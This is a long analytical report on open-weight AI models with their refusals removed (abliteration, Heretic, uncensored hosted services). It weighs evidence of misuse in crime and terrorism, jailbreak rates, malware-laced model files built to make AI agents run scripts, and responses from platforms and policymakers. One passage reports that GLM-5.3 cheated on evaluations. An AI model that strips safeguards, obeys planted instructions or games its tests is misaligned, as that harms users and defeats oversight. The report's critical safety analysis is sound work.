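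The application figures have the same weaknesses as the model counts. They come from a search of public code on GitHub, which returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the company probably missed many projects in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The search would also miss criminal services that keep their code private, as anyone running a serious one has reason to do.

### Venice.ai and the commercial market

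Venice.ai sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio. These include mainstream products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as models that the company advertises as uncensored. Customers don't need a powerful computer or any knowledge of model hubs. Sokhansanj had found hosted modified models to be rare in 2025, so a company using them as a selling point is a notable change.

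Venice also paid Dolphin's creator to modify a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, using both fine-tuning and a technique that acts on the model's internal directions. Venice reported that the modified model refused 2.2 percent of requests in the company's own test. Volunteers then uploaded 73 repackaged copies to Hugging Face, some of them from the same large accounts that copy hobbyists' work. At least one of Venice's other products is a model that somebody had altered with Heretic.

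10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either Venice's service or the commissioned model. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

Modified models are a commercial product as well as a hobby. Venice charges for a service that leaves out limits on a model's behaviour, although Hartford argued in 2023 that such limits should come from the service provider. Venice can close a customer's account, but it cannot cut off people who use the 73 copies.

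### Counts from later in 2026

The 10a Labs data end in early March 2026, and the later figures are rougher. Some come from Weidmann, who had an interest in showing that Heretic was popular. He wrote in *Heretic 1.2 released*, posted under the name -p-e-w-, that more than 1,300 Heretic models had been published after three months, including repackaged copies. He said this was more than a third of all abliterated models ever published. By May he had told the Financial Times that people had made over 3,500 models with the program and downloaded them 13 million times, The Irish Times reported. Download counts also have the faults already described.

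Researchers with no such interest found a similar trend. In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The report drew on research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. NCITE also found that abliterated models outnumbered those whose makers removed refusals in other ways. *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, a French web consultant's guide, counted 8,159 models on the site with "abliterated" in their names as of 23 September (Guézennec, 2026).

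If these counts are comparable, which isn't certain, the total has grown by about 600 a month since February. That is much faster than in 2024, but growth doesn't seem to have accelerated during 2026. The counts are probably all of repositories, so many of the 8,159 will be copies. A search for "abliterated" also misses models with other labels, such as the one on Venice's list with "Heretic" in its name. As more people use the Heretic program and name their models after it, searches for "abliterated" will become a less reliable guide to the number of modified models.

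## Documented misuse and how strong the evidence is

By 2026 anyone could find a modified model that would answer almost any request, but counting such models doesn't show how much harm people have done with them. Claims of misuse range from claims that a criminal could download such a model to claims that somebody used one in an attack. The table sorts these claims by what they establish.

| Level | What the evidence establishes |
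|---|---|
| Available | Anyone could obtain a model that would help with an offence |
| Advertised | A service or uploader offers such a model for a harmful purpose |
| Discussed | Offenders, or people who want to offend, recommend it or ask about it |
| Used | Somebody used it to prepare or commit a real offence |
| Needed | Without it, the offence would have failed or done clearly less harm |

Download counts and compliance rates are evidence of availability. Even strong evidence of availability doesn't establish misuse, because a model with a million downloads may never have contributed to a crime.

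### Three technologies that reports often merge

Accounts of AI misuse often group modified models with jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that an unaltered chatbot answers something it would normally refuse. DW reported in July 2026 that several media organisations had got dangerous answers from ordinary models this way. A company that hosts its own chatbot can block a jailbreak once it notices it.

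Many downloadable image generators are not trained to refuse requests, and any filter is a separate program. They can do serious harm, particularly through fake sexual pictures of real people, but this misuse does not depend on methods for removing refusals.

According to *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, groups linked to ISIS and al-Qaeda got practical help from chatbots by circumventing their safety filters. That describes jailbreaking, which is easily confused with the use of modified models but isn't evidence about them. The OECD also labels the summary as AI-generated, which makes it a poor basis for its claim that the help led to deaths.

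### How Lin and colleagues traced uncensored models

The most detailed study of how criminals might use these models is by Lin and colleagues, published in August 2025. They counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, including base models, then looked for websites, software and forum posts that used them.

Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each would have taken at least ten minutes to install, so the researchers could not test them all. Many uploaders also wrote incomplete descriptions. The researchers therefore traced how models were related. They collected 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 training datasets, and drew a graph linking each one to what it was built from. A model might be a compressed copy of another, a blend of two, or a version fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

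The researchers labelled 2,436 of the models, half as censored and half as uncensored, and trained a neural network to predict the labels of the rest. The network used each model's description and those of its neighbours in the graph, and learned which neighbours mattered most. If somebody had fine-tuned an uncensored model on toxic data and written nothing useful about it, the network could still identify it from related models. The network correctly classified 98.9 percent of the models with known labels, compared with 85.4 percent for a Llama model given only the descriptions.

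Those labels came from descriptions and tags, so the accuracy figure mostly measures agreement with what makers said about their models. The researchers also tested models directly by giving 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 censored ones. The uncensored models answered 69.3 percent of the requests and the censored ones 23.1 percent, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. The paper treats all 84 as confirmed uncensored models, although on average nearly a third of their replies contained a refusal.

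The test included a dozen models for each uncensoring method. The abliterated models answered 68.0 percent of the requests, compared with 12.5 percent for the originals. Fine-tuning raised the figure from 20.6 to 77.6 percent, an almost equal gain. This supports Neel Nanda's 2024 view that abliteration could do nothing that fine-tuning couldn't.

Lin and colleagues identified 548 abliterated models, compared with 1,620 that people had made by training on uncensored data. The real number of abliterated models was higher, because another 8,647 entries were compressed copies, some of which must have been made from abliterated models. Even so, many of the models a criminal could download in mid-2025 were made without the method published in 2024.

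The researchers found 3,826 of the models, a third of the total, on five other hubs, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope.

### Websites, software and forum posts

| Where Lin and colleagues looked | Starting material | Found to use or promote uncensored models | What it was mostly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories of AI websites | 853 applications | 52 | Erotic role-play (37) |
| GitHub | 1,045 repositories | 229 | Private chatbots with benign purposes |
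| Three underground forums | 16,106 listings | 32 | Advertising services (20) |

To learn which models the websites used, the researchers read settings pages and users' discussions and monitored network traffic. They could identify the models for only 65 of the 188 websites that looked relevant, so 52 is a minimum. Because they searched specifically for sites that advertised uncensored services, the result doesn't show how common such models are among AI websites in general.

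The study classifies 43 of the 52 websites as malicious services, but its definition of cybercrime includes erotic role-play and erotic fiction, which are legal for adults in many countries. Only ten websites offered help with hacking or malicious code, and at least one of those presents itself as an assistant for people who secure software. The study's count of "malicious functionalities" among the models themselves is even broader, since it includes medical advice and mental health.

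The results from GitHub are milder than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers classed 14 of the 229 applications as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling and none for hacking. (10a Labs later classed 25 percent of its own, larger collection as malicious, using different criteria.) One of the 14, a chatbot that imitates Hitler, runs on a small base model that never had any refusals to remove and that its maker trained further on Hitler's speeches and writings.

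The forum posts are the most direct evidence about criminals. Twenty of them advertised applications such as WormGPT, whose seller had promoted it on a hacking forum since 2023 and claimed that it ran on GPT-J, which is also a base model. In the other twelve posts, experienced users explained how to build a private equivalent, and one shared a script. Lin and colleagues found the posts by searching for model names, so they would have missed any seller who kept the model's name secret. They also had to rely on the sellers' claims, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate.

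This is good evidence that people advertise and discuss uncensored models for criminal purposes. However, the study doesn't trace any particular fraud or break-in to one of these models, and 32 forum posts and ten hacking websites are not enough to support its claim of "widespread abuse".

### Sexual exploitation

The study's findings on Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, come closer to showing actual use. Lin and colleagues found that the service ran two Dolphin models, renamed to conceal their origin. At least 183 accounts reported paying for membership. In 2024, 404 Media reported that data stolen from the company included users' prompts describing child sexual abuse. The company prohibits such prompts and has begun removing them, but some users have tried to evade its rules.

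In countries where written material of this kind is illegal, those prompts may be evidence of an offence. It is less clear that the offence involved a model without refusals, because paying customers could also choose commercial models such as GPT-4o. The Dolphin line is also older than abliteration, so the service could have existed without the 2024 paper.

### What hackers and scammers said in 2026

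Later findings from security companies mostly concern what offenders discuss. NPR reported research by Alice, the company run by Noam Schwartz, into a cybercrime forum where one user wanted to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended Heretic. This shows that would-be fraudsters had heard of the program by May 2026, but not that anybody made the calls.

Other hackers were interested in jailbreaking, even though they could have altered the model's weights. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Some had gotten the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. If prompts are enough to jailbreak a model, hackers have little reason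 to modify it.

Some uploaders openly market their modified models to attackers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one whose makers say they built it for offensive cybersecurity and that it has produced working ransomware. The ransomware claim is advertising, and the only evidence for it is the makers' word. Legitimate security testers also call their work "offensive cybersecurity". Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". That is true, but a model named for cyberattacks is likely to attract some users who plan to carry them out.

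Evidence of real criminal use is much better for commercial models than for modified open ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for hacking, scams, surveillance and other purposes. Anthropic could see what those customers were doing. Nobody can write an equivalent report about modified models running on private computers, so the difference in evidence doesn't prove that criminals prefer commercial models.

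### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, tested how much help AI models would give a terrorist and released the results of a pilot at the United Nations in mid-2026. The pilot covered 27 models and almost 2,500 requests, according to a notice about the launch from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight, and two of those were modified versions that anyone could download. The testers made each request once, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

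The organisation tried to measure uplift, which most earlier tests had not done. It ran web searches on the same subjects to see what a competent person could find in a similar time, then judged how much the model's answer added. About a third of the responses gave usable help by that standard. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online.

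The two modified models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The other models were not very secure either. Across all the models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals, and another 15 percent warned the user about the danger but then supplied the content. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user admitted a harmful aim and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research.

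A person with an ordinary chatbot and a plausible excuse can therefore get much of the same help. With a modified model, they don't need to invent the excuse or try again after a refusal. That would make the most difference on subjects where ordinary models usually refuse. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a 2026 news article, reports that models refused about 80 percent of requests concerning explosives. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, such as avoiding detection, so removing refusals would help less there.

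The pilot tested only two modified models and 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed. The figures of 89 and 100 percent measure compliance, not uplift. The graders judged only text, so the results don't show whether a novice could have acted on it.

### Whether terrorists would gain much

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin had taken a more sceptical view earlier in the year in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026). They argued that generative AI can make terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they can do. They considered many of the feared uses hypothetical, because predictions tend to start from the worst case instead of from what terrorists have been seen to do. They also pointed out that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt.

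The director of Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a modified model on a private computer is cheap, accessible, simple and adaptable, and no company can observe its use or withdraw it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks terrorists wouldn't bother with such a model, but it doesn't answer the argument about efficiency, since people can adopt a convenient tool without becoming more dangerous.

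Experts interviewed for *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* raise a similar doubt. A would-be terrorist can already find bomb-making information online without AI, and a research manager at Moonshot, an organisation that works against extremism, asked whether getting it from a chatbot makes a qualitative difference. Some responses did add something in the benchmark's comparison with web searches, which partly answers the question. But a test of written answers can't show whether that addition would turn a failed plot into a successful one.

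Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the US counterterrorism research consortium, worries less about models giving users instructions than about models encouraging them. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. There is little evidence so far of chatbots radicalising people. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, wrote of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise towards political violence. In that case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, before people were abliterating chatbots.

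### Plots and attacks on record

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and had links to more than 70 deaths.

These figures are evidence of use, but they don't separate modified models from commercial chatbots, so they can't show how many cases, if any, involved a modified model. "Linked to" is also a loose term, because the total can include a death in which the killer consulted a chatbot while planning, even if the chatbot added nothing important.

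GNET's list of cases from 2025 includes a foiled plot in Singapore, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a school in Finland and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Court records show that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research the Finnish stabbing, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate report described in SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025), based on a database of that year's plots, found that more perpetrators were turning to "freely available AI products".

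That phrase could include a modified model, but it fits a well-known commercial chatbot at least as well. An attacker may not need a modified model. In the investigation SOFX describes, eight of ten chatbots assisted users who presented themselves as teenagers planning violence. Claude, the most reliable at discouraging them, refused in 68 percent of its responses.

The most specific claim about an uncensored model comes from a pro-ISIS chat room. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, told NPR about a participant who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on a building in the United States. NPR's report mentions no attack or arrest connected with the claim. The participant may have been boasting, and "uncensored" might mean a modified model, a commercial service advertised that way, or a jailbroken chatbot. The claim is evidence that an extremist discussed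 such AI, but it doesn't establish that anyone used it.

### Why use at home leaves few traces

The known cases probably overrepresent commercial chatbots, because using them leaves better records. A company that runs a chatbot has the customer's account and often the conversation, which police can request. The company may also notice the misuse, as Anthropic did. Running a model on a home computer creates no such record and, as NPR pointed out, doesn't require an internet connection.

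The results of misuse don't show which model was used either. A phishing email written with a modified Llama looks like any other, and its victim is unlikely to learn how it was written. Prosecutors rarely need to prove which program a defendant used, because fraud is a crime regardless of the software involved. Court records may therefore omit the model even when the police know which it was. Prosecutions also lag behind offences by months or years.

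Running a model locally leaves some evidence on the offender's computer. The model is a file of several gigabytes, and the program that runs it may save conversations. Police who seize the computer can find both if they think to look. They usually seize devices in terrorism investigations, so they are fairly likely to find a terrorist's modified model eventually. But they may never seize the laptop of a fraudster working from another country, so the absence of a named model in fraud cases is very weak evidence that fraudsters don't use modified models.

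### Malware in "uncensored" downloads

People who download modified models can also be victims. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malicious files (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). All five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names and used GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers.

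Two of the five concealed a program that would let a stranger control a Windows computer. The program did nothing while it sat in the model file. On 26 November the uploader changed hidden instructions that accompany the model so that its replies would begin with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. The other three targeted people who let an AI agent operate their computer, and were designed to make the agent download and run a script.

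The title's "2400+ victims" overstates what Düzgün found. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads, and the article acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the instructions for starting it. The two repositories involved account for 1,946 of the downloads, so most people who downloaded those files may never have seen the instructions, and others would have seen them but not followed them.

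By 29 November all five repositories had been disabled, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available through Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

Malware also appears in uploads that aren't modified models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an ordinary OpenAI tool. The fake had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it in May, over 80 times as many as the five malicious models combined. But "uncensored" is a good lure because the original model's developer doesn't publish an official uncensored version, so users have to trust a stranger's file and have no official one to compare it with.

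This is stronger evidence than most claims of misuse, because Düzgün examined the malicious files directly. It shows that criminals exploit the demand for modified models, but the attack would have worked just as well with a model that still had its refusals.

### GLM-5.3 and more capable models

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that could give only limited help. The modified Llama 2 from 2023, for instance, got the recipe for Tylenol wrong. Removing a refusal does little harm when the model's answer would be bad, but it matters more when the model can do the work competently.

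Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which became available in late summer 2026, is a clear example. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking ability. Both models had to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results.

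| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of a program's execution in open-source projects, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test. In a separate trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

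This weakens the objection that a criminal could find the same information elsewhere. Someone who finds an explanation of browser flaws through a search engine still has to understand it and write the code. GLM-5.3 can find the flaw and write the code itself, so its user needs far less skill. The benchmark's comparison with web searches would therefore understate how much an agent like this can help.

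The model's refusals could be removed, but getting harmful answers hardly required it. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, and Stokel-Walker reports that the model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. That is far more than the $5 Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, but only one person has to pay it because the modified model can be shared. By November, others had uploaded modified versions.

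Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open competitors look dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's abilities twelve days earlier, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular also found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model broke its instructions in other tests by Irregular, so some high scores may need checking, though cheating on a test can't account for the working attack on the browser.

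The model is not an isolated case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Models with abilities similar to those of the best closed models will probably be available to download within about half a year, and people will probably be able to run them without refusals soon after.

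*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time for someone to plan an attack and for investigators to discover it and identify the software used. A hacker would probably need to rent servers to run such a large model, which would leave payment records that running a small model on a laptop doesn't. Investigators may therefore have a better chance of detecting any criminal use of the most capable open-weight models than they have had with small ones.

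## How platforms, companies and governments responded in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people could download an open-weight model, with its refusals already removed, that was nearly as good at hacking as one Anthropic had restricted to selected users. The leading model hub removed such models only occasionally, and few developers published tests of how well their models resisted tampering. Governments could have required hubs to refuse these models or developers to run such tests before releasing their weights, but the US government left open-weight models out of its main safety programme.

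### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The wording comes from *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a copy kept by ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms.

Whether a modified model breaks this rule depends on what "designed" means. A model without refusals will write malware on request, but it will also write a crime novel or summarise a trial, and its weights don't show which use its maker intended. Stokel-Walker points out that removing safeguards doesn't necessarily mean the maker intended the model for attacks. The clause on malicious code is just as unclear, since a model writes such code only when a user asks for it, and users can often get the original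 model to write it too.

A less noticed clause applies more directly to modified models. According to ConductAtlas, users must take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that somebody could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing refusals increases that risk. The two modified models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with most or all requests for help with terrorism, so Hugging Face could probably cite this clause against many uploads. It would then have to explain why it accepts base models, which also have no refusals. The clause may apply only to Australian users, because ConductAtlas describes it as applying to all users but elsewhere labels it as a rule for Australian ones.

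Hugging Face can act without a precise rule because another clause, which ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* reproduces, lets it moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. The company also has milder options than deletion. When users flag a model as high-risk, it says it considers making the model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access.

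### One removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed that this model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, and also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Other people's models also remained, some openly marketed for offensive security. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

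The label is the most likely reason. The policy's wording about design fits a model offered expressly for cyberattacks but not a similar model with a blander name. If Hugging Face decides this way, uploaders can keep a model online by describing it differently, and the rule limits how models are advertised more than what people can download.

That doesn't explain why other models with equally blunt labels stayed up, though Hugging Face may not have reviewed them. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. It has also left clearer violations online. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes tools for making pornographic images of celebrities, which the policy forbids. So a model's presence on the site is weak evidence that Hugging Face considers it acceptable.

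Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. The 2024 argument about marginal risk left out this distinction.

### GitHub, Ollama and the Nvidia deal

GitHub hosts Heretic and many applications built on modified models. It is more explicit than Hugging Face about allowing material with both good and bad uses. GitHub lets people post material for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and says it assumes "positive intention". In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular item to disrupt an ongoing attack.

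GitHub also has rules specifically for AI projects. They ban any project that encourages or suggests using language models to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. A general program for removing refusals seems to comply with these rules as long as its makers don't recommend it for one of the banned purposes.

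Ollama has gone further and promoted modified models itself. Hugging Face's decisions don't automatically apply to Ollama's library, as the malware of November 2026 showed.

On 2 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* divides this price into about $11.9 billion for the company and $1 billion in shares to retain its staff. In the announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would continue to support open models from every developer and wouldn't require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. It mentioned improvements to safety and model evaluation but did not mention modified models. Outside coverage also focused mostly on commercial questions, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026)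 asks whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products.

The agreement hadn't changed the content policy by 21 October, according to ConductAtlas, and the document was still dated April 2025. The Energy Mag reports that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, so the October removal happened before Nvidia took control. It is hard to guess whether Nvidia will be stricter or more lenient. It has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does, but it also sells the chips that people use to run open models and has campaigned publicly for those models.

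### A paid service without refusals

People who download a model from a hub have to find a computer that can run it, which is difficult for a model as large as GLM-5.3. Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, runs models for its customers instead. It was founded in 2025 and named after the technique. On 31 August 2026 it launched a paid online version of GLM-5.3 without most of the usual safeguards.

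Abliteration's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers, including security testers, teams that deal with abuse on online platforms, machine-learning researchers, companies that need artificial training data, and defence and government contractors. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The service also can't generate images or video.

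Customers can add their own rules through what the company calls a policy gateway, which checks each request and then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates it. In one example on the home page, the gateway refuses to help a user harass a colleague. A business could use the gateway to control what its staff or its own customers do with the model. But it offers no protection against a customer who is planning harm, because the customer writes the rules.

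A hosted service could at least keep records of misuse, but Abliteration advertises that it retains no data by default. This policy appeals to companies with confidential code and would appeal just as much to criminals.

The company also says that removing refusals leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. Anthropic found something similar when it abliterated GLM-5.3. According to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026), the model's scores on three public refusal tests fell from about 90 percent to 3, 2 and 12 percent, with no significant loss of capability. However, capability tests wouldn't reveal the kind of change in judgement that Fafuła found in smaller models.

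Critics objected mostly to the lack of any outside control. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in popular models with their safeguards removed. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". TechCrunch reported in September that the service had complied with requests for code to steal passwords from a web browser and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen, though this doesn't show that its answers would make a user more able to cause harm.

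On 23 October Abliteration launched a cheaper model, which it described as a version of one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and developers were rushing to repair their systems. Wright criticised the timing in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026). Abliteration said the model was for defenders and the owners of products who need strong hacking ability. But attackers also had a use for it that week, and because Abliteration leaves the model's limits to its customers, it can do little to help defenders without helping attackers too.

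### Testing before release

Abliteration could offer GLM-5.3 because Zhipu AI had released its weights. Developers know that people will remove refusals, so they can test before release what their model will do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and hacking to make it as dangerous as they could. The retrained model was less capable in those fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its threshold for high risk. It may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models in biology, but OpenAI judged that it wasn't a substantial advance over what people could already download.

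In the study, OpenAI assumed that the model's refusals would be removed and tested how much harm it could do without them. That is more useful than measuring how well the refusals survive, as long as no known defence reliably withstands fine-tuning. The weakness is that the company chose the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. A comparison with other open models also becomes easier to pass each time somebody releases a more dangerous one, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking like a big step.

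Judging by Casper and colleagues' review of technical reports, OpenAI's example doesn't seem to have become normal practice. In July 2026 Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of resistance to abliteration. He may be strictly right, because OpenAI studied what tampering would enable, not how difficult the tampering would be. Hadley also asked developers to disclose whether they had tried to strip their own safeguards and what happened, which OpenAI had done a year earlier.

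Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, shortly after the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested the version hosted on the company's servers. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so removing its refusals might make little difference to hacking. The tests don't show what a modified copy would do on subjects where the original does refuse, such as explosives.

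The most detailed public test of refusal removal on GLM-5.3 came from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Anthropic published it on 29 September, weeks after the weights became available. Testing at that stage can warn people who defend computer systems, but it can't affect the decision to release the model.

### Washington's voluntary framework

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. A crackdown on illegal sellers would not affect models that people openly give away.

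On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies also had to set the capability threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order explicitly gives no authority to require developers to get a licence or permission before releasing a model.

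The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). This applies equally to people who use modified models. Prosecuting misuse avoids having to guess what the uploader of a model intended, but it happens only after the harm is done.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. Officials previewed it for AI companies on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and gives the government 30 days to review a covered model before release. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once their developers have released them. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to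 publish the text, so the public knows these terms only from people who saw it.

The arrangement leaves out open-weight models, which seems backwards if the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, since a developer can still withdraw a closed model afterwards. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Participation would presumably still be voluntary, so the extension would do little about GLM-5.3 or Kimi. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says that the arrangement depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill and that "China doesn't care about that".

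The administration dealt with Chinese models separately. After reports in July that it might ban their use in the United States, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open weights. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed it, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. At a White House summit on 29 September, the president and leading technology executives signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". Wright writes that Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". Anthropic published its findings on GLM-5.3 the same day, and the pledge by American companies does not bind that model's developer.

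Enterprise DNA reports that a bipartisan bill to create a light federal framework had stalled in the House in a dispute over whether it should override state laws.

### European rules and international advice

The European Union has binding rules, but they apply mainly to the original developer. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it and meet other basic duties. The law exempts openly released models from some of these duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them under attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA notes.

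A code of practice that accompanies the law comes close to requiring developers to test for refusal removal. It calls for developers to build safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release a model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the law.

Under EU law, people who modify a model can become its provider, with legal duties of their own. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliterating a large model can cost a few dollars, while training it costs many millions, so the volunteers and small companies that remove refusals are very unlikely to reach that threshold, however much they change what the model will do.

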